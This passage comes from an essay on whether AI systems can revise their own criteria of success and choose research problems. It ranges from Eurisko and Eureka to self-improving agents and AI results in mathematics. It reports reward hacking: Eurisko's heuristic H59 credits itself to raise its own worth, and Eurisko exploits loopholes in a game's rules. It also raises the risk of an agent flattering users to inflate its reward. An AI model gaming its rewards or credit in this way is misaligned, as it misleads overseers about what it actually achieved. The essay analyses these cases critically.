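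AM could change how interesting it rated a concept, but not the rules it used to rate interest. Its successor, Eurisko, could change the rules too. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored each heuristic as a concept with a worth between 0 and 1,000, so heuristics could examine and rewrite one another. In one case, Eurisko tried to broaden a heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change. It then tracked how well these rules worked and kept two, one of them modified.

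This is criterion revision in a modest sense, since the failure of the earlier change gave Eurisko a reason for it. Another heuristic, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see at first what made it so good. He then found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This change had no reason behind it except credit and could only raise H59's own worth, and Lenat rejected it once he understood it.

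H59 was hard to guard against because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually made a small part of the program inaccessible to them. Another new heuristic was to eliminate every heuristic written by a machine. It happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, which solved the problem.

Eurisko's best-known success shows that what counts as reward hacking depends on whose purpose one has in mind. Lenat entered the program in a national tournament for a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants built about 20 large ships, but Eurisko built 96, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured. It won in 1981 and 1982. Some of its designs exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships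 that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes rather than insights into naval warfare, but he wanted to win the tournament, and by that criterion the designs were good. The organisers wanted a plausible simulation and changed the rules after the first win, so people rather than Eurisko revised the game's criterion. Lenat also helped to judge Eurisko's heuristics. About every 12 hours he went through its results, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%.

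### Why the programs ran dry

AM made discoveries less often the longer it ran. Lenat first blamed its fixed set of heuristics, which became less useful as AM's concepts moved further from the ones it had started with. That diagnosis led him to build Eurisko to discover new heuristics, but this proved much harder than he had expected.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) gave a deeper explanation, which Lenat had set out in part the year before. It emphasised how the programs represented concepts. AM defined each concept by a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. To generalise "a set whose members are all sets", for example, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the code and get "a list whose members are all lists", which is also a sensible concept. AM was making small changes to short programs, and many of the results were meaningful because Lisp is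 so well suited to mathematics. As AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and such changes seldom produced anything useful.

Heuristics had this problem from the start, since many contained more than a page of code. Lenat broke them into many smaller parts with fixed roles, such as a condition to check or a message to print at the end. This cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three, and Eurisko began to produce useful heuristics. But it still found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

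Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko at MIT, argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a discovery program also stalls if it cannot use its own discoveries as material for further ones. AM had reached the idea of number through a rule that converted lists of equal length into one standard list. The rule worked with only a few simple ways of grouping lists and could not be applied to its own result, so AM used it only once. Lenat himself named the standard lists "Numbers" and so connected them with arithmetic.

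These explanations are compatible, but there is little evidence for choosing between them. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Both explanations imply that a system needs to express its criteria in a form where small changes make sense. Language models have an advantage because they can edit a page of code with some understanding of its purpose.

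### Rewards that a language model writes

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used this ability to write rewards for simulated robots. The natural measure of success is often useless for training. If a robot hand gets a point only when it has turned a cup halfway round, an untrained hand gets no points, and its score doesn't show which movements were promising. Researchers therefore write a more detailed reward that, for example, gives points for moving the fingers closer to the cup. The detailed reward is a proxy for the original measure, which the paper calls the fitness function, F.

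Eureka searches for the reward function R that gives the highest value of

F(A(R)),

where A(R) is the behaviour that a robot learns when it trains on R. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains a robot on each one that runs and measures the result with F. GPT-4 then sees the best reward function, along with a record of how each of its parts changed during training, and writes 16 more. A full search has five such rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task.

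Across 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 (83 per cent), with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. Without the record of each part's progress, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Many of the best rewards had little in common with the experts'. A few tended to give low values where the experts' gave high ones, yet trained the robots much better.

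Eureka revises proxies very well, but it has no way to check whether F is the right measure. Ma and colleagues recognised that F might not capture what people want, and tested a variant in which people judged the robot's behaviour. A person wrote comments on how a simulated humanoid ran, and GPT-4 changed the reward accordingly. The resulting robot ran a bit slower but more safely and steadily. Twenty people who were new to the project compared videos of this robot with videos of one trained on Eureka's best original reward, and a large majority preferred the new one. The change counts as criterion revision because it had a stated reason, lowered the speed and produced a result that outsiders preferred, although a person identified the problem with the gait and GPT-4 translated that feedback into code.

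Other researchers let a system learn its own learning rule. In AlphaZero, that rule includes a formula that compares the network's predictions with the results of games. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) replaced such formulas with a computer-discovered rule for what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The rule developed in toy environments but also worked to some extent on Atari video games. A system from Google DeepMind, published in 2025, learned its rule from many agents in more complex environments and outperformed human-designed rules on the Atari games.

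Some learned rules change during training. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes an agent that adjusts its own objective while it learns a single task. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson and Lu (2024) made the learned rule depend on how much training time remains, so an agent can change its balance between trying new actions and using what it already knows.

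In this research, "objective" means the formula used to adjust an agent's weights, not the goal the agent pursues. The agent still pursues reward from its environment, and researchers prefer one formula to another if it leads to more of that reward. For example, a learned formula could replace the one used to train AlphaZero, but the program would still win at chess by checkmate.

In 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton proposed letting the reward itself adapt to experience. An agent helping someone get fit might combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and change the combination in response to the person's feedback. The agent could replace every measurement, but it would still choose among measurements by how satisfied the person was. This is more flexible than a fixed fitness function, since people can change their minds. But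 the agent could also raise reported satisfaction by flattering the person.

### Agents that improve themselves under a broad goal

The systems described so far improve a reward or a learning rule for a given task. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more choice. An agent could train its own model, rewrite its harness or do both, and the improved agent then took over the next round. The initial agent was the open model Qwen3.8-27B with a very simple harness, and there were up to ten rounds of three hours each.

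The experiment had three conditions:

- **Broad goal.** The agent should improve its capabilities without losing existing ones, and choose the direction itself.
- **Named capability.** The agent should improve at reasoning, knowledge or using tools, but it did not know which tests the researchers would use.
- **Benchmark feedback.** The agent should improve on a particular benchmark and could ask for its scores.

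In the conditions without benchmark feedback, agents had to write their own tests to find out whether a change helped. A separate program held the official tests and the records of each version, and the agents could not edit either. Lenat similarly prevented Eurisko's heuristics from changing part of the system. The separate program accepted any new version that ran properly, whether or not it was better, so a higher official score did not make a change more likely to be accepted.

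The table gives the results, in per cent, for agents that improved themselves. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, AIME 2026 of competition mathematics and SimpleQA of short factual questions. The last row combines three separate runs, each with feedback on a different benchmark.

| Condition | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
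| Broad goal | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Using tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
| Benchmark feedback | – | 60.0 | 18.0 | 65.6 |

Under the broad goal, the agent gained eight points on GPQA Diamond, or about 48 more correct answers out of 594, through a single accepted change to its harness, with its weights unchanged. On AIME, it gained only three more correct answers out of 90. It did worse on the other two tests, although its instructions were to avoid such losses. Its own tests evidently did not reveal them, and it could not see the official ones.

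Telling an agent which capability to improve helped with that capability, but the gains were uneven. The agent told to improve its knowledge gained three points on SimpleQA by changing its harness. The new version then wrote 48 training examples, trained its model on them and gained three more points. This second gain is the clearest sign in the study that an improved agent could keep improving itself, but the agent also lost 12 points on GPQA Diamond. The agent told to get better at using tools solved only two more of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench. Its AIME score rose by almost 17 points, more than the score of the agent told to improve its reasoning.

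Benchmark feedback led to the highest Terminal-Bench score and a moderate gain on AIME. On SimpleQA, the agent finished 16 points below its starting score, even though it could ask for its score. Each condition was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that a more exact criterion always leads to more improvement.

Stronger models weren't reliably better at improving the agent either. Qu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra improve the Qwen agent from outside. Under the broad goal, Astra raised its scores to 70.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 60.0 on AIME, but Sol's ten changes to the harness lowered them to 60.6 and 36.7. Sol used just over one of the 30 hours available, while the agent that improved itself used almost 29.

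Whether the agent with the broad goal improved overall depends on how one weights the tests. The plain average of its four scores rose from 53.2 to 54.0, but if SimpleQA counts double, the average fell from 59.0 to 58.7. The instruction to improve its capabilities doesn't settle which weighting is right. As with the bus passengers' time, somebody has to decide how much factual knowledge to give up for better scientific reasoning.

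Qu and colleagues call their environment, RSI-Env, open-ended because agents can choose what to improve and how. Chen and colleagues define open-ended self-improvement more strictly, requiring that a system also change the criteria of improvement, with no fixed standard outside it. Like nearly all the systems they survey, RSI-Env does not meet that definition, because its agents devised proxies for an aim people had given them and the official tests stayed fixed.

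### The regress argument

A sceptic can extend the regress in the search for a better measure of interest to argue that a fixed standard at the top is unavoidable. To revise a criterion for a reason, a system needs a further criterion for comparing the new one with the old. If that further criterion is fixed, the system has only found a better way to meet it, as Eureka does with F. If the system can revise the further criterion too, it needs another one to do so, and so on. It seems that a system must have a fixed criterion at the top, go through an endless series of criteria, or at some point change a criterion without a reason.

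The argument describes the present systems well. The fitness function ranks above Eureka's rewards, the environment's reward ranks above a learned update rule, and the instruction to improve ranks above the agents' own tests in RSI-Env. The argument also explains why making more parts of a system editable does not by itself lead the system to revise its criterion. Eurisko could edit nearly everything, which allowed one of its heuristics to assign credit to itself.

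But the argument is mistaken, because a system could revise each of its standards in turn while relying on the others. Each revision relies on some standard that stays fixed during that revision, but it doesn't follow that the same standard stays fixed through all of them, just as everybody's having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everybody's mother. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, and who can replace any plank as long as they stand on others.

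Suppose a program generates conjectures and ranks them by how surprising they are, how briefly they can be stated and how much later work they lead to. It gives a high rank to the fact that e^π − π is very nearly 20, which is surprising and brief. Many such near misses lead to no later work, so the program revises its standard of surprise to count a coincidence as surprising only if it is exact or part of a pattern.

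Next, the program finds that it ranks new subjects too low because nobody has had time to build on them. When a recent conjecture is brief and, by the corrected standard, surprising, the program now gives less weight to later work. Finally, it finds that some statements are brief only because a single word stands for a long definition, so it starts counting the length of the definition too. All three standards have now changed, each for a reason, and none of them ranked above the others throughout.

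A critic could object that the program followed a hidden fourth standard all along, such as making its standards agree. But agreement alone would not have led to these changes, because the program could have reached it more easily by deleting whichever standard conflicted with the others. In self-play, small models rewarded when their own answers agreed learned to repeat one answer, whether or not it was right. The reply to the regress therefore works only if something besides agreement limits which revisions are acceptable.

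### What piecemeal revision would require of a machine

To revise its criterion of success, a machine would first need several standards that can conflict, in a form it can examine and change bit by bit. A language model can state and amend standards in words, which is a large advance on Eurisko. But the standards that guide its behaviour depend on its weights, so they may differ from the ones it states. If they do, editing a written list of principles would do little to change the model's behaviour.

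A program that revises its own standards would also need to trust some particular judgements more than its general rules. For example, a mathematician would doubt a new measure of interest that ranked prime numbers near the bottom. A program could keep a collection of such cases and check each proposed standard against them. It should be able to revise the collection too, but not every time a case conflicts with a proposed standard.

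Some of the evidence has to be outside the system's control, such as the record of whether a conjecture led to later results. A system that can rewrite that record can make any standard look good. Protecting the record still leaves the system free to change its aim. Eurisko, for example, could have remained free to change which discoveries it valued, as long as no heuristic could alter the record of which heuristic had made each one.

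The revised standards must also be usable in later revisions, or the system will stall in the way Haase described. And the system must keep a revision made for good reasons even if it lowers the system's score. If the reward is the old score, ordinary reinforcement learning makes revisions that lower it less likely, however good the reasons. A grader could instead reward well-founded objections to the score, but the system might then learn to write objections that persuade the grader without being well founded.

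Outside criticism would help with this, since people can notice faults that all of a system's own standards miss. Even if people had to approve every change, their approval need not be a fixed criterion at the top, because people also revise their standards in response to reasons, sometimes including reasons that a machine gives them. The librarian in the earlier example could persuade the school that its pupils need help with what they read online, and the school would then judge the library differently. A machine could make the same case, and the school would still be entitled to refuse.

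## Who chose the question in AI-assisted research

AI systems have more room to choose a question in research than in a game or a benchmark, because nobody fixes the whole subject in advance. In mathematics, AI systems have now settled several of the best-known open problems. In the publicly documented cases, people usually chose the problem and gave it to the system.

### Famous problems and the people who picked them

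In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model produced the result while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes such tests as a continuing part of how the company develops its models.

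The problems in such a collection need some preparation. Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who lists them on a website, worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). By August 2025 Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000. OpenAI later worked on a larger scale, releasing 722 papers in 372 groups in October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems.

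In July, Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that if a polynomial transformation passes a certain simple test, another polynomial transformation can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for suggesting the problem.

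Alpöge supplied both the problem and a direction for the work on the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He was trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and steered the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. The proof descends from an argument by Stepanov that settled a related question. That argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an equation has the same solution, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The plan was to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, a technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, which is 1,000 for a sum of length one million. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

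Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had tried the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis, in the summer. Anthropic says he asked Claude to make a real attempt at it and left the mathematical choices to Claude. The hypothesis is that, for a certain function, all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of those zeros. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subordinate agents. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the figure to 67.2 per cent.

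Suppose several unknown real numbers add up to 4 and their squares add up to 10. At least two of them must be positive, because a single positive number would have to be at least 4, making its square at least 16. Claude's argument also draws a conclusion from a sum and a sum of squares, but in a far more elaborate setting where zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off the line contribute negative ones.

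This is one of the better examples of an AI system choosing a problem, since Claude ended up with a result that nobody had requested. But mathematicians had been raising the same percentage for decades, so Claude moved from one known problem to another rather than formulating a new one. Sumner's later messages were mostly variants of "keep going", similar to the automatic messages that kept the agents on the simulated island active.

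Claude had even more independence in another August project, but no say over the goal. A small team at Anthropic wanted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s, in a form that Lean could check. People wrote one line, the statement of the theorem. They sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but Claude's agents wrote, checked and proved all the intermediate statements toward that goal over eleven days. Deciding which intermediate statements to prove takes the same skill that Simon described in the naval departments that worked out the details of a battleship.

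### Twenty-four results in information theory

Famous problems could be a misleading sample, since people had to pose them before they could become famous. Tian and Narayanan looked at more ordinary work. They used an AI-assisted search to find information-theory preprints posted before 25 October 2026, and added two manuscripts from OpenAI's collection. They rated all 24 entries in their comparison F-0, meaning that people had formulated the problem.

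The 24 entries cover fewer than 24 questions because four prove the Courtade-Kumar conjecture and two refute a second conjecture. Tian and Narayanan call their selection illustrative, not exhaustive, and say that the result describes their sample and implies no limit on what AI may formulate in future.

Disclosure is a bigger difficulty. For 11 of the 24 entries, the public account did not even show whether the person had sent a single prompt, held a long conversation or built an automated search. An F-0 rating is still reliable where the conjecture was in print years before the model existed, but less so where the question first appeared in the paper itself. Tian and Narayanan also wonder whether authors would be willing to disclose that an AI system had originated their problem. Authors would have a reason not to, since mathematicians get credit for asking good questions.

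One entry in the survey did produce a new conjecture. It grew out of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns a row of fair coin tosses and a copy of the row in which each toss has a probability p of being wrong. The Courtade–Kumar conjecture is that no single yes-or-no fact about the original row reveals more about the copy than the result of one toss. When p is 0.1, for example, the result of one toss carries 0.531 bits of information about the copy. The majority result of three tosses carries only 0.457 bits, although it depends on more of the row.

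Mahdavifar and Beirami gave generative AI high-level direction, and it produced the proof of the conjecture. They also asked what happens when the summary can have k bits instead of one. They found that when the copy is almost pure noise, an eight-bit summary based on a Hamming code, a standard error-correcting code, does better than the obvious choice of keeping the results of eight tosses. The same holds for every larger k, because one can add the results of further tosses to the eight-bit summary. For two to seven bits, they searched selected families of codes and found nothing better than keeping the toss results, so they conjectured that nothing better exists.

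Tian and Narayanan credit the authors with selecting the constructions and computations in this second part and interpreting the evidence. Asking about k bits after one bit is also a natural next step, as a student might replace a rectangular field with a field of any shape. If the system had proposed the step, and it had changed the course of the work, the entry might have reached F-1, even though the mathematics would be the same.

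### Counterexamples and a sense of direction

Many of AI's famous results in mathematics are counterexamples. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers discussed this pattern in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) and named the unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures among the cases. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts AI's advances in mathematics into two kinds, counterexamples and new uses of known techniques on existing problems. Both depend on earlier questions. A counterexample needs a claim to refute, and it makes news only if people had believed the claim or tried for a long time to prove it.

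Gowers did not think that logic alone could explain the pattern. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. One can state this as the existence of a number N beyond which the claim holds, but nobody would call N an example that Vinogradov had found, because the hard part was the argument about every odd number beyond it.

Gowers suspected that the explanation lies in how language models search. They know a great deal of mathematics and work fast, so they can try many unpromising ideas until one succeeds. People can't search this way, so they have to develop what Gowers calls a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere. The difference between the two methods grows with the depth of the search. If a proof takes six steps with ten options at each, a computer can try all million paths. With 15 steps, there are 10¹⁵ paths, but someone who can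 reliably narrow each choice to two options has only 32,768 left to try.

Problem formulation requires a similar judgement, because in both cases somebody has to estimate what a question is worth before knowing the answer. Gowers's conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro give a small piece of evidence about this judgement. The model often reported that it had failed to answer the question but had reduced it to a much narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without any obvious progress. The model generated new questions easily but was less good at recognising which of them brought the solution closer.

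Gowers expected language models to overcome this weakness, probably soon, and wrote that the post might soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August. The November result on the Riemann hypothesis was a proof, not a counterexample, which already weakens the pattern Gowers started from. The proof is less clear evidence about a sense of direction. Alpöge chose the analogy that the argument follows, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the result seems to have required the guide's expertise, unlike other recent results. But Claude also judged correctly where to go next when it chose √X.

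Gowers also suggested that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would be a sign that the hurdle had gone. That solution used a method unlike anything Gowers had considered and led to much further work. Even such a proof would not settle where the question came from, since the cap-set problem was already well known when people solved it.

### Problem solving as a proxy

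Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, asked what mathematicians want from solved problems. His essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, lists several aims of the subject, including building theories, understanding the world, training new mathematicians and creating works of lasting beauty. Progress on one aim used to bring progress on the others. A hard problem led to a new technique, a group of researchers formed around it, and their students wrote the textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore count solved problems as a proxy for progress on the other aims.

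Tao expects AI to break this connection because generative models are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it measures, and because AI companies have a financial interest in achievements they can demonstrate and quote. Tao then revises the goal of problem solving step by step.

| Goal | Why Tao found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| Solve as many open problems as possible | It rewards a flood of wrong solutions |
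| Also verify the solutions | A verified proof may be one that nobody understands |
| Also make them clear to mathematicians | A readable proof may still have no effect on anyone's work |
| Also have mathematicians digest and accept them | The results still have to enter the standard theory of the field |
| Also incorporate them into that theory | Tao offers this version as possibly final |

A machine would have to revise its success criteria in this way. Each change is made because the previous goal could be met and the result could still disappoint, and each new goal is harder to meet. The last two stages depend on people who had no part in the proof, and Tao thinks authors and their tools cannot optimise them on their own.

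Verification may be enough for someone who only wants to use a theorem, such as an engineer who needs a guaranteed bound and does not care whether the proof is enlightening. Tao argues, however, that many applications become feasible only after mathematicians have fully digested the underlying theory. This seems right for applications that depend on a whole theory, but less so for those that need only a single bound.

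The Riemann hypothesis is a test of Tao's argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March interview in which Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof met the formal criterion within a day. It is still unclear whether it also provides new ideas of this kind, because it is very long and rough. One expert told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Alpöge expects people to simplify the proof greatly, and if they do, it could still prove as valuable as mathematicians had hoped.

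The verifier in this case could check whether a solution met the stated criterion, but not whether it served the reason people chose the problem. An AI system that picks its own problems would need some grasp of such reasons, or it would choose whichever problems are easiest to state and check.

### Conjectures, methods and definitions

A conjecture or definition that other mathematicians took up would be better evidence of problem formulation than another solved problem. Programs have proposed conjectures for decades, as AM did with unique factorisation. A later example is the Ramanujan Machine, which Raayoni and colleagues described in 2021. It searches for formulas that match well-known constants to many decimal places. One of its formulas gives e, the base of natural logarithms, as

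e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …)))

Stopping after the 8 in this pattern gives 2.7183, correct to four decimal places. The program's formulas are conjectures, because agreement to any number of decimal places is not a proof. The conjectures were new, but people had chosen the constants, the type of formula and the test, and the program's designers had already considered why a new expression for e would be interesting.

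Disputes about new methods are usually about how new they are. Claude's bound on the zeros combined two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000. Anthropic's mathematicians thought the decisive step was to treat the positive and negative parts together, when one might have treated them separately. Gowers reports that experts were often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decided that a suitable colleague could have found it with the right small hint. But many human proofs also look this way in hindsight, and these experts had not found the hint themselves.

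The value of a definition takes longer to judge. Mathematicians keep a definition if it makes later theorems shorter or lets them ask questions that nobody could ask before. Tao describes the last stage, in which mathematicians find a result's natural generality and its place in textbooks, as the slowest. A concept that an AI system introduced in the autumn of 2026 could not have got that far by December, however good it was, so its absence from textbooks is weak evidence about its value. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis must also contain a great many intermediate statements, and mathematicians have barely started to search them for ideas they can use elsewhere.

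### Research ideas before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals from people and a language-model agent. Forty-nine specialists in language processing each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, and the agent wrote proposals on the same topics. Seventy-nine specialists reviewed the proposals without knowing which were which. They rated the agent's ideas higher for novelty, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on a topic were distinct.

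In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 specialists carry out randomly assigned ideas, which took each of them more than 100 hours. Reviewers then judged the finished projects. Scores fell more for the agent's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, and the agent's lead disappeared. The reviewers in the first study had read only the proposals, and a proposal can sound original but still lead to a disappointing experiment.

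The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones do well at a related skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 chose its experiments more efficiently than human experts did.

Choosing experiments well requires judging which results would be informative, so TasteVal comes closer to problem formulation than most tests. It is also evidence against the idea that language models can only try things at random until something works. But the researchers set the eight tasks, and a model can be excellent at finding the most informative experiment even when the question is not worth asking.

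Work inside the laboratories is divided in the same way. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Such figures measure how much of their research people can delegate, and they cover only tasks that somebody had already decided to hand over.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

In biology, there has been a public disagreement over who guided an AI system. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes.

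CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the Copenhagen team had already made much the same discovery in unpublished work it had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

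Two groups can find the same system independently, so overlap alone does not show that either side is wrong. If people told the agents which kind of enzyme to look for, the agents solved a problem that people had set. If the agents noticed an odd group of genes and decided it deserved attention, they did something closer to problem formulation. Someone with the original instructions and the agents' logs could tell which happened, but the announcement of an enzyme is not enough.

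As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. A biologist would probably ask that next, and it is a better question than many, because CRISPR became useful only after people had worked out its function.

### Inability and lack of occasion

A model that is given 4,000 problems has no chance to propose its own. Laboratories have good reasons to supply the problems. A famous problem has an agreed statement, and a proof checker can often confirm the answer. Years of failed attempts, 167 in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, also show that it is hard. If a model invented a question and answered it the same afternoon, experts would first have to decide whether the question mattered, and then whether anyone else could have answered it as quickly.

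The lack of AI-formulated problems among the famous results is therefore weak evidence of inability. Thousands of researchers outside the laboratories use these models every day and can ask them for questions. If the models regularly gave excellent ones, some of those researchers would presumably have said so. The lack of such reports is some evidence of inability, but it is limited because Tian and Narayanan's sample covers a single field, authors have reasons not to disclose such help, and most people turn to a model with a question they already have.

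When researchers did let models choose, the results were mixed. The early idea generators repeated themselves, and their proposals lost their lead when put into practice. GPT-5.6 Pro kept offering Gowers narrower questions that proved unproductive. But Claude moved from a hopeless problem to a related one on which it could make progress, and in TasteVal a newer model chose experiments more efficiently than experts did. These results are more consistent with a weakness in judging questions than with a complete inability to judge them.

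Better records would help settle who chose the question, but current authorship practices do not provide them. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and researchers at Google DeepMind still sign with their own names. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI, and the share that use it is probably higher. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical preprints, requires contributors to state how much of the text an AI system wrote and how much of it they understand themselves. It could also ask who proposed the question. Anthropic went further with Claude's work on the zeros and published detailed transcripts, so other researchers can see when Claude turned from the Riemann hypothesis to the percentage and what Sumner had said just before.

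## Arguments that no algorithm can set its own problems

Better records could show whether a person or a machine chose a question in a particular case, but some philosophers and biologists argue that a machine could never choose one. They define an algorithm as any procedure that a general-purpose computer can carry out, so their conclusion would apply to future AI systems as well as present ones. Arguments this broad are hard to test, and a premise that rules out every algorithm may also imply that the human brain can't set its own problems.

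### Lovelace's objection

The oldest of these arguments concerns the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If the same is true of all computers, any problem a computer poses must have come from the people who programmed it.

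The objection is true if it means that everything a computer does follows from its program and input, apart from hardware faults, but that leaves room for new problems. It would exclude them if it meant that people already have each result in mind when they write the program, but that is false. A person can tell a computer to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits without knowing that the answer is 81. Turing (1950), who used this puzzle in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wrote that machines often surprised him. He thought people denied this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

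A person still posed the puzzle, so the example only shows that a computer can produce new answers. Turing's remarks on learning machines go further. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, whereas someone using a computer for ordinary calculation tries to keep track of its state at every moment. He also explained how a machine with fixed rules of operation could change its rules. The ones that change are less ambitious and hold only for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Similarly, the arithmetic that a language model's computer performs stays the same, but training and notes change how the model responds to a request.

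Turing also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. If learning from others disqualified a machine, it would disqualify people too. A machine that pursues a question nobody gave it would count against Lovelace's objection. The island agent that tested its own prediction about throwing a block while falling is a small example, although the researchers had encouraged experiments in general.

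### The Lovelace Test

Surprise is a weak standard, because faults surprise people too. *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) describes an imaginary factory robot that mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper. In the passage, which *The Lovelace Test Responds* (tra38, 2015) quotes at length, some designers like the result and see it as a step towards a new kind of car, but nobody would credit the robot with inventing it.

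Bringsjord and his co-authors therefore proposed a stricter test. An artificial agent passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces an output.
2. It can repeat the process behind the output, which was not a hardware fluke.
3. Its designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a fuller version of the last condition, in which the explanation must appeal to the agent's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

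*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that nothing can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build an agent could also explain its output, given enough time. On this view, if the agent learns, they could work out which data led to the output. Bringsjord told Vice that this was the point of the test. He said in a Mind Matters interview, *Thinking Machines?* (2020), that deep learning doesn't pass either, because people deliberately engineer its set-up. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues nearly the opposite, that models trained without human labels come closer to passing because there is no expert behind their output.

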